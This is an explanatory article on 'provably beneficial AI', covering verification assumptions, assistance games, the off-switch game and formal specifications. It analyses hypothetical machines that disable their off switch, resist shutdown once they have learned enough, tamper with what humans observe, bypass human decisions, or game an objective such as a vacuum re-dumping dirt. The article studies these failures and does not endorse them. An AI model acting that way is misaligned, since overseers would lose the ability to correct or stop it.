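# Provably beneficial AI through verifiable objectives and separately checked reasoning

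## What a proof about an AI system can and cannot cover

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "provably beneficial AI" for AI whose design supports a mathematical argument that it serves human preferences. Developers today mostly train a system and then test it for dangerous behaviour. Russell wants engineers to start by writing down what the system must achieve, then build it from parts they understand and prove that it meets the requirement before deploying it. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell compared the usual practice to waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make its contents safe.

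Other researchers pursue much the same aim under different names. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) call it "Verified AI" in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Russell, use the term "guaranteed safe AI" in their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, seeks safety mechanisms whose guarantees engineers can analyse before deployment. These groups differ a good deal in what they would prove.

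### The standard model of AI

Russell's complaint starts with how AI researchers define intelligence. Their definition, taken from philosophy and economics, is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner receives a goal and a cost function, and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from numerical rewards, receives a reward $r_t$ at each time $t$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and it learns the behaviour that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Control theorists minimise costs and economists maximise utility in the same way. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls this pattern the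 "standard model".

Giving machines fixed objectives worked well while they could do little. A robot that can only roll around a laboratory can safely take the order "go to the lift", because the person giving it can foresee nearly everything that might follow. Russell used this example in an October 2026 interview, recounted in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). Once a machine can do many things in the open world, people no longer manage to state their objectives completely and correctly, and the machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A capable machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist interference.

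Russell's usual real-world example is the social media algorithm that maximises clicks. In his *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, he argued that such algorithms learn to make users more predictable instead of learning what users like. His evidence came from theory and simulation. He said the companies do not give researchers the access a large experiment would need.

Russell's alternative definition, in *Safe AI*, is that machines are *beneficial* to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives. Those objectives are in people, so the machine has to start out uncertain about them and learn from what people do. The assistance game formalises this with a machine that maximises a human's payoff without knowing what that payoff is. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) keeps the standard model as an extreme special case, for tasks where people can write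 the objective down in full.

Large language models fit neither description. Their developers train them to imitate human text, and Russell suspects that they pick up human goals from it. He considers this worse than the Midas problem because nobody knows what the objectives are. He also doesn't think the solution is a machine that knows exactly what people want, which he called unattainable in the 2026 interview.

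### Valid steps and false premises

Any plan to replace testing with proof depends on a distinction that a small example makes plain:

> Every mushroom that grows under oaks is safe to eat, and the death cap grows under oaks. Therefore the death cap is safe to eat.

The logic is faultless, so anyone who accepts the first line has to accept the second, even though acting on it may kill them. *Logical Pinpointing*, an essay on what makes arithmetic true, uses "valid" only for conclusions that follow inevitably from their premises, and treats checking a belief against the universe as a separate matter.

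The first line contains two axioms, which are premises that the reasoning takes as given. Logic alone cannot prove them, but a mycologist can test them against the world. The second line follows from the first by an inference step, which draws a conclusion from premises using a stated rule. The rule here is that whatever holds of every member of a class holds of each one. Somebody who had never seen a mushroom could check this step. A set of rules is sound if true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Soundness does not guarantee a true conclusion when a premise is false.

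Because the rules are fixed, a computer can check a proof. A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics whose checker takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. People can therefore leave the search to a machine they do not trust and use the checker to decide whether to accept the proof it finds.

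A certificate generalizes this idea. It is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and its validity implies the desired property. For example, finding two factors of a very large number may take years, but multiplying them together instantly confirms that the number is not prime.

A proof about a system is meant to show that the system meets its specification, a mathematical statement of what it must or must not do. The rule "Keep at least two metres from every object while moving" is easy to turn into a specification. Seshia and colleagues point out that it is much less clear how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells people apart from other objects.

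### If A holds, system S has property P

Every guarantee in this field has the form "if assumptions A hold, then system S has property P." Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write it as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ" in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) starts from the older notation $M \models P$, "model M satisfies property P", and explains that engineers add a description E of the environment to make their assumptions explicit. A verification tool takes descriptions of the system, the environment and the property. It returns either a yes, sometimes with a certificate, or a no, typically with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails.

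The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, have a machine-checked proof that its C code does what the specification requires, and they have taken unusual care over the assumptions behind it. *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions. They include that about 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct, that another 1,200 or so lines have started the machine up properly, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that nobody has tampered with it. The developers also assume that the model captures every channel through which information can leak, which they know is false because the model omits timing. Their proof that secrets stay secret therefore holds only for the channels in the model. They advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause trouble.

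A verified system can go wrong either because an assumption is false or, as Russell and colleagues explain, because the system has property P and P was the wrong thing to ask for. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A proof that this robot maximises the dirt it collects would be correct, but the owner should have asked for a clean floor.

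Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. Verifying a system means showing that S has P whenever A holds ("Did I build the system right?"). Validating it means showing that A and P are the right ones ("Did I build the right system?"). Unlike verification, validation cannot end in a proof, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to compare P against.

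Some critics conclude that proof only moves the problem. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that somebody still has to show that the model of the world matches the world, and would rather work out the threats directly. Proof does move the problem, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much smaller the problem becomes. For seL4, it is well worthwhile, because a reviewer can check a short list of specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. For a machine that acts among people, the assumptions A have to include something about how people behave, and nobody has a short, accurate list of assumptions about that.

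Testing also relies on assumptions, though testers state them less often. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided the roads and other drivers' behavior stay the same. That figure may no longer hold if people get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Calculations that combine failure rates also depend on assumptions. If two redundant sensors each fail at most once in $n$ uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in $n^2$ uses, or one in a million when $n = 1000$. If fog blinds both sensors at once, the joint rate can be as high as one in a thousand.

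An assumption can be slightly false and still useful. *why theorems a brief defence* gives the example of a safety theorem about software in a Newtonian world, which could be strong evidence about the same software in a quantum world. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of an engineer who calculates the forces in a structure as if steel beams were rigid, then checks that those forces would bend a real beam only a little. Here the engineer can estimate the size of the error. Where that isn't possible, Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs, so that its operators at least learn when the guarantee no longer holds.

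### Russell's four research threads

In his Senate testimony, Russell named four lines of research towards AI that is safe by design. Each makes it possible to check a different part of the system.

Preference learning concerns the objective, and Russell includes three methods in it: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns from the rankings; constitutional AI, in which the model criticises its own outputs against written principles; and assistance games. He claims a theoretical framework for provable benefit only for assistance games. One of its theorems is that a machine unsure of the human's payoff has an incentive to let the human switch it off. He described the other two methods, which companies already use, as "highly porous".

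Formal oracles make the inference steps checkable. An oracle of this kind only chooses which mathematically correct step to take next, so everything it produces follows from what people put in. According to the testimony, such systems cannot deceive or give incorrect answers, which is too strong a claim unless the inputs are true. An oracle given the line about oak trees would report that the death cap is safe. In 2024, Russell described the outputs more exactly, as the true consequences of the inputs.

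Well-founded AI is Russell's term for systems built from components with precise meanings, so that properties of the whole follow from properties of the parts. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he described it as a rigorous understanding of how a system works, "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do". His preferred tool is probabilistic programming, in which a program is a probability model. One of his examples, in the slides of *Safe AI*, detects people who run many fake accounts. The program's opening lines specify that an honest person has one login, that a dishonest person typically has about a hundred, and that the share of honest people follows a Beta(20,1) distribution, whose mean is about 95%. A critic can find and dispute each of these axioms, which nobody can do with a deep neural network because any such belief is somewhere among billions of adjustable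 numbers. In 2022 Russell predicted that AI would return to modular designs like this within a decade. In 2024 he complained that companies had chosen a technology about which no one can make high-confidence statements.

Formal methods, the established field of proving programs and circuits correct, deals with the implementation. Russell told the senators that the field overlaps only slightly with AI research. The other threads depend on it, since a theorem about assistance games applies to a household robot only if the robot's code makes it behave as the theorem assumes.

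### What authors have meant by "provably"

Russell himself has often used "provably beneficial" to refer to a theorem about an idealised game, in which the robot and the human are mathematical players. Slides from one of his talks, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), show a small decision tree in which a robot can act, switch itself off or wait for a human's decision, next to the line "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial". In another set of slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, he openly lays out a plan that starts from an idealisation: define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, prove that the human is better off with the robot, and then move the theory gradually towards reality. *Human Compatible* sketches the theorem he would eventually like to see proved, that a machine with certain components, connected in a certain way, would with very high probability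 serve humans almost as well as the best possible machine with the same computational and physical capabilities. He added that researchers were a long way from proving anything of the kind for really intelligent machines.

Dalrymple and colleagues treat a guarantee as a quantity that is always relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. This is much weaker, because the estimate gives no assurance at any given time unless one knows how fast it converges.

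People who verify software use "verified" in a narrow, rigorous sense, to mean that a proof checker has accepted a proof about particular lines of code, and they tend to be careful with the word. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warned that inappropriate claims about seL4 could have serious consequences in real systems. Paulson (2022), in *Mathematical truth, mathematical modelling and axioms*, similarly notes that even when the abstract design of a cryptographic protocol is right, the software that carries it out may contain fatal mistakes.

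Tegmark and Omohundro go furthest. They want hardware whose rules are "provably physically impossible" to break, including chips that will not run software without a proof of safety, and they argue that anything weaker is inadequate. Their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find it.

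The reasoning works for a finite machine with a complete description, although the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. It does not work for a drone flying outdoors, because nobody has a complete description of the drone and the air. In that case, the absence of a proof shows only that a violation occurs in some world compatible with the axioms, which may not be our world. Any proof that someone does find covers only the worlds in which the axioms are true. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error when a computation represents a physical device, and proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

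## Objectives the machine must learn from people

Russell's answer to the problem of writing down human objectives is not to write them down. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for designing a machine:

1. Its only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what humans do.

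"Preferences" covers everything about the future that a person might care about, and "what humans do" includes giving orders, asking for things, leaving things alone and building things. In an example from Russell's slides, a robot told to "fetch some coffee" treats the order as evidence that coffee is worth more to this person than the robot had assumed. It doesn't need to know what the person thinks of the vase on the table as long as it leaves the vase where it is.

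The second principle, uncertainty about the objective, changes a machine's behaviour only together with the third, which lets the machine learn about the objective from people. If the machine can never learn more, it can average over the candidate objectives and treat the average as a fixed objective, as in the standard model.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these ideas into a formal game, which most researchers now call an assistance game. Its players are a human H and a robot R, and its parts are:

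- a set of world states $S$;
- a set of actions for each player, $A^H$ and $A^R$;
- a transition distribution $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the chance of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible preference parameters, and a payoff function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
- a prior distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over the starting state and the preferences, and a discount factor $\gamma$.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and reward parameter $\theta$. Only the human, not the robot, sees $\theta$. At each step both players see the state, choose actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same payoff. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$.

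An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, has a machine watch someone act and work out which payoff function would make those actions optimal. It assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game the person may do better by teaching the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human who can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot that then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. In the version on Russell's slides, a paperclip is worth $0.49 to the human and a staple $0.51, and the robot starts out treating every split of the dollar as equally likely.

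Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would conclude that staples are worth more and make 90 of them, adding $45.90 for a total of $46.92. If the human instead gives up two cents by making one of each, the robot learns that the human is nearly indifferent between them and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best strategies for the game reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent acting on incomplete information, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$. This is exponentially easier than solving a general game between two players with private information, but POMDPs of any realistic size are still intractable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement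 Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes when the robot is unsure of the objective. Suppose the robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options.

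- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth $E[U]$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human lets it go ahead if $U$ is positive and switches it off if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$.

$\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0. The same holds on average, so $E[\max(U,0)] \geq \max(E[U], 0)$, and waiting is never worse than either alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

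Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$. Waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones, waiting is worth $6(1-e) - 8e = 6 - 14e$. This is better than switching off, which is worth 0, only if $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%.

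The robot's tolerance for human error shrinks as it becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Probability that U = +10 (otherwise −20) | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never strictly best |

A robot certain that $U = +10$ gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for several models of limited human rationality, that a machine will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. The gain from waiting must also outweigh the harm of the interruption. In the 0.99 row the robot gains only 0.2 by waiting, so if it assigned the interruption a utility of −0.3,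 it would go ahead without asking.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about $U$. If lightning decided whether the robot stopped, waiting would be worth some fraction of $E[U]$, which can't beat the better of acting and switching off. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to wait exactly:

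$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track $U$ closely. The second is the robot's expected loss if people overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

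Sometimes the robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off. Designers also cannot make every robot very uncertain about its objective without making it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

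### What if the robot's beliefs are wrong?

All these expected values use the robot's own probabilities. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) analyzes what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. One time in ten, a sign error in the code makes the robot compute $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

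The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The disastrous combination (sign error and $\theta = 1$) happens 5% of the time and loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever they do. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

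Next, Carey hard-wired the switch so that it overrides the robot's choice. The human can now order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which yields $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. This stops working if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch is available. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down is no better, since a healthy robot then shuts down too. A reward equal to what the robot expected to earn by continuing works only while avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, because a faulty robot will avoid the switch for even a trivial gain.

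Carey's patches do not meet requirements that most researchers share. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists these requirements: people can safely turn the machine off, the machine neither blocks nor forces the use of its off switch, and it works effectively the rest of the time.

Carey's games don't contradict the off-switch theorem, because the theorem assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct, and in these games they aren't. Similarly, Russell says that the theorem that an assistance-game robot has non-negative value to people requires assumptions about which preferences the prior allows and how it is biased. Carey argues that engineers can't rely on giving the robot a prior broad enough to include the truth, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and the approximations they use instead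 will have errors. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module with verified code that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong, and thinks it feasible to build this into an assistance game. The off switch could then be formally verified, with far fewer assumptions to check.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as an important limitation, and the example above shows why. A fourth option would let the robot disable the switch, find out $U$ in some other way that reduces the payoff by $c$, and then act only if $U$ is positive. This option is worth $6 - c$, while waiting for a fallible human is worth $6 - 14e$, so the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever $c < 14e$. If the human errs one time in ten, this is true for any $c$ below 1.4.

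*Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the general argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have made against Russell's approach. A machine that is unsure of human preferences has a reason to respect people's corrections, but it has a better reason to keep running, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on its conclusions without consulting them. Since it can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

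A machine that learns its objective from people can do harm if its learning rule leads it to something other than what they really want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people shout at it to stop making blue paperclips, it learns that blue was wrong. It then concludes that people like red and covers the universe in red paperclips.

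In an exchange with Yudkowsky in the same article, Russell objected that the machine fails only because its prior gives zero probability to everything people actually want. He added that even if the prior leaves out their true preferences, it may include a close substitute. Pursuing that substitute would give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which would probably still be far better than what they could achieve unaided. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the machine should ask permission for that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

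Yudkowsky replied that the machine will stop listening to people once the drawbacks of gathering more evidence outweigh the benefits, even if it is still uncertain. For any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write, he expects the machine's average guess at that point to be disastrously far from human values. People would need to switch the machine off only if its learning rule were flawed, and in that case it wouldn't let them fix the flaw.

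Yudkowsky is right that deference offers little protection against errors in the robot's prior or learning rule, because the robot uses both to decide whether to defer. Carey's sign error illustrates this. Neither Yudkowsky nor Russell has proved his position on the wider question. Russell's close substitute is close by definition, but someone would still have to show that a real prior contains one and that the robot settles on it. Yudkowsky predicts that every rule now available ends in disaster, but nobody has tested these rules at the scale he has in mind.

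### What behaviour reveals about preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour does not determine preferences, which makes a good prior harder to write. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a way of behaving, $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion, and an observer sees only $\pi$.

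Their first theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes one line, since a planner that produces $\pi$ no matter what the reward is will satisfy the equation. Observing the person more doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. The simplest explanations of any behaviour include that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, and that they value each action purely for its own sake. If $(p, R)$ is the sensible explanation, then $(-p, -R)$, which has the opposite reward function, is about equally simple. In Russell's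 example of a lost chess game, either the loser wanted to win and played badly, or they wanted to lose and played well.

The usual model of a fallible human has the same ambiguity. In this model, a person chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R(a))$, where $\beta$ measures how rational they are. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $R$ leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers who fit this model assume, surely correctly, that $\beta$ is positive, though they did not learn this from the data.

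Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions". They do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless, because people constantly judge one another irrational and often agree, which means that people must share some of these assumptions. Russell accepts that the machine needs a realistic account of human thinking, including our habit of working through layers of goals and subgoals instead of weighing every possible action. In a proof, the account of how behaviour depends on preferences is an axiom. Designers must supply it and justify it on grounds other than the behaviour they are trying to interpret.

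### When the human cannot see what the robot sees

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

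| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human on version 1.0 says no, because the average payoff for that version is −1. A human on version 2.0 says yes. The expected payoff is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which gives an expected payoff of $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. This is the only optimal strategy, even though the human is perfectly rational.

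Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and need never defer if the assistant knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, the assistant can, counterintuitively, defer less often when the human has more information, when the assistant has less, or when the two can exchange short messages. Garber and colleagues also cite *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), in which an assistant can have an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

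The assistant in the file example serves the human well when it bypasses them. A robot can therefore be beneficial, in that it maximises the human's expected payoff, without always letting the human decide. In the original game, these looked like the same property. If the robot's payoff function might be wrong, people may want it to ask anyway and accept a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4.

### Many people, and people who change

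With more than one person, the robot needs a rule for trading off their preferences. Russell's slides include a result by the economist John Harsanyi for people who share the same beliefs about the future. He showed that any policy that can't be improved for one person without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of their payoffs. The slides also include a later result by Critch, Russell and Desai for people with different beliefs, in which the weights shift towards those whose predictions come true. Neither result specifies what the initial weights should be.

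People who know that a robot is learning from them may also mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) noted that impossibility theorems about voting carry over to games in which a robot assists several people. In the version they studied, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. People have a reason not to exaggerate, because doing so means choosing an option they like less. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people's work reveals their preferences straightforwardly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions. That condition would not hold if the machine did nearly all the work.

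Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035, and warns that the machine might gradually mould people into wanting things that are easier to provide. The basic game excludes such changes by keeping $\theta$ fixed.

### Playing assistance games at scale

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the player sees the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them a point, and each wrong one loses them a point.

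The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The best version built only 7% of the house. Most early attempts to place a block were mistakes, so the assistant learned to do very little. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a system that plays Go by searching through possible future moves. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and the search uses those estimates to compare actions.

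The assistant trains with a simulated human, so the quality of the simulation matters. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two models that simply maximise the reward. Both predicted real players badly and built much faster than people do. The most useful model imitated recordings of five people over 18 games and added some planning. It completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, against 80% for people. The researchers could fit this model because they knew what each player wanted, having given the players their blueprints. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem inside the game, but researchers can't assign people their goals in the rest of life.

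With this simulated human, AssistanceZero cut the actions the human needed from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, much as chatbots are early in their training, built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced ones.

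This is good evidence that deep learning can play an assistance game, which Yudkowsky had doubted in 2022. It is weaker evidence about control. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about right. The experiment also had no off switch. In one variant, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks improved PPO slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

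Two theoretical papers from July 2026 examine the limits of what can be computed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over repeated rounds. These methods achieve $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the reward of the best joint strategy, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

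Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. In their example, a human and a robot are building either shape A or shape B. At one point, the next block must go on the side for A, but can go on the side or on top for B. If the human puts it on the side, a robot that takes actions literally raises its probability for A from $b$ to $2b/(1+b)$, which is still below 1/2 if $b$ was below 1/3. So when the human wants A and the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, the robot builds B whatever the human does. A robot that expects to be taught reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make that clear, and switches to A. Critics of this approach worry about people who aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a robot that expects to be taught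 still responds more to what people do.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed a version for language models, in which chat messages are the actions and a description of the user's task is the hidden $\theta$. One model plays the user, and another judges whether the assistant completed the task. Much of this now exists. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training on simulated conversations of up to five turns, with users' goals extracted from real chat logs and hidden from the assistant. The quality of the simulated user matters here, as it did in Minecraft. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites a finding that simulators fine-tuned for the role yield better assistants than models prompted to act as users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds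 parts of a request so that the assistant learns to ask about them within a limited number of turns.

Such training rewards asking good questions. It does not give the model an explicit probability distribution over goals that an engineer could inspect, so the off-switch theorem applies only if the model behaves as though it had one.

### Theorems and premises

The mathematical results in this area are secure, but each takes something as given:

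| Theorem | What it takes as given |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the human is never worse than acting or switching off | The human knows U and chooses rationally; asking is free; the robot has no other way to learn U |
| An assistance-game robot has non-negative value to people | The robot's prior meets conditions on what it allows and how it is biased |
| Every reward function fits every behaviour | Nothing about how people plan |
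| The robot can always defer to a human who knows all it knows | Shared payoffs, a rational human, free feedback and a single decision |
| People's work reveals their preferences to a shared robot | They earn enough of the total reward themselves |

The first two of Russell's three principles are design requirements, and engineers would have to show that a particular machine meets them. The third rests on the premise that people's actions depend on their preferences in a way the machine's model captures. Researchers can test such a model where they already know what someone is trying to do, as in the Minecraft study, but elsewhere they have to assume that it holds.

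## Objectives written as formal specifications

Some researchers would rather write down at least part of the objective as a formula than have the machine learn all of it from people. A verifier can then check whether the machine satisfies the formula, and critics can see exactly what the machine has to do.

### Turning a requirement into a formula

Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman at home, and her daughter insists that it must not make her fall. An engineer starts by defining a predicate, *fallen*, which is true in every state of the world model where the woman is on the floor and did not mean to be. The simplest formula forbids all those states:

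$$G\,\neg\,\text{fallen}$$

Here $G$ means "at every moment" and $\neg$ means "not". No real robot could meet this requirement, because the woman sometimes falls when no robot is near her.

Probabilistic temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is, allows something more realistic:

$$P_{\le 0.001}\,[\,F^{\le 24\text{h}}\ \text{fallen}\,]$$

$F$ means "at some moment", so the probability of a fall in the next 24 hours must be at most one in a thousand. A verifier can check this by working backwards from the deadline. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of a fall within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if she has already fallen in $s$. Otherwise $x_0(s) = 0$ and

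$$x_k(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s)\, x_{k-1}(s')$$

where $T(s' \mid s)$ is the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$, given how the robot behaves. The requirement holds if $x_k$ is at most 0.001 in the starting state, for the $k$ that corresponds to 24 hours.

A robot that never lets the woman leave her chair also meets this requirement. Engineers therefore add formulas for what the robot must achieve, for example that she reaches the kitchen within ten minutes of asking, with probability at least 0.95.

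The formula also doesn't distinguish falls that the robot causes from falls that would have happened anyway. Suppose the woman would fall 20 times in 10,000 days without the robot. The robot prevents 15 of those falls, but its charging cable trips her on five other days. She now falls on ten days, exactly one in a thousand, so the robot passes.

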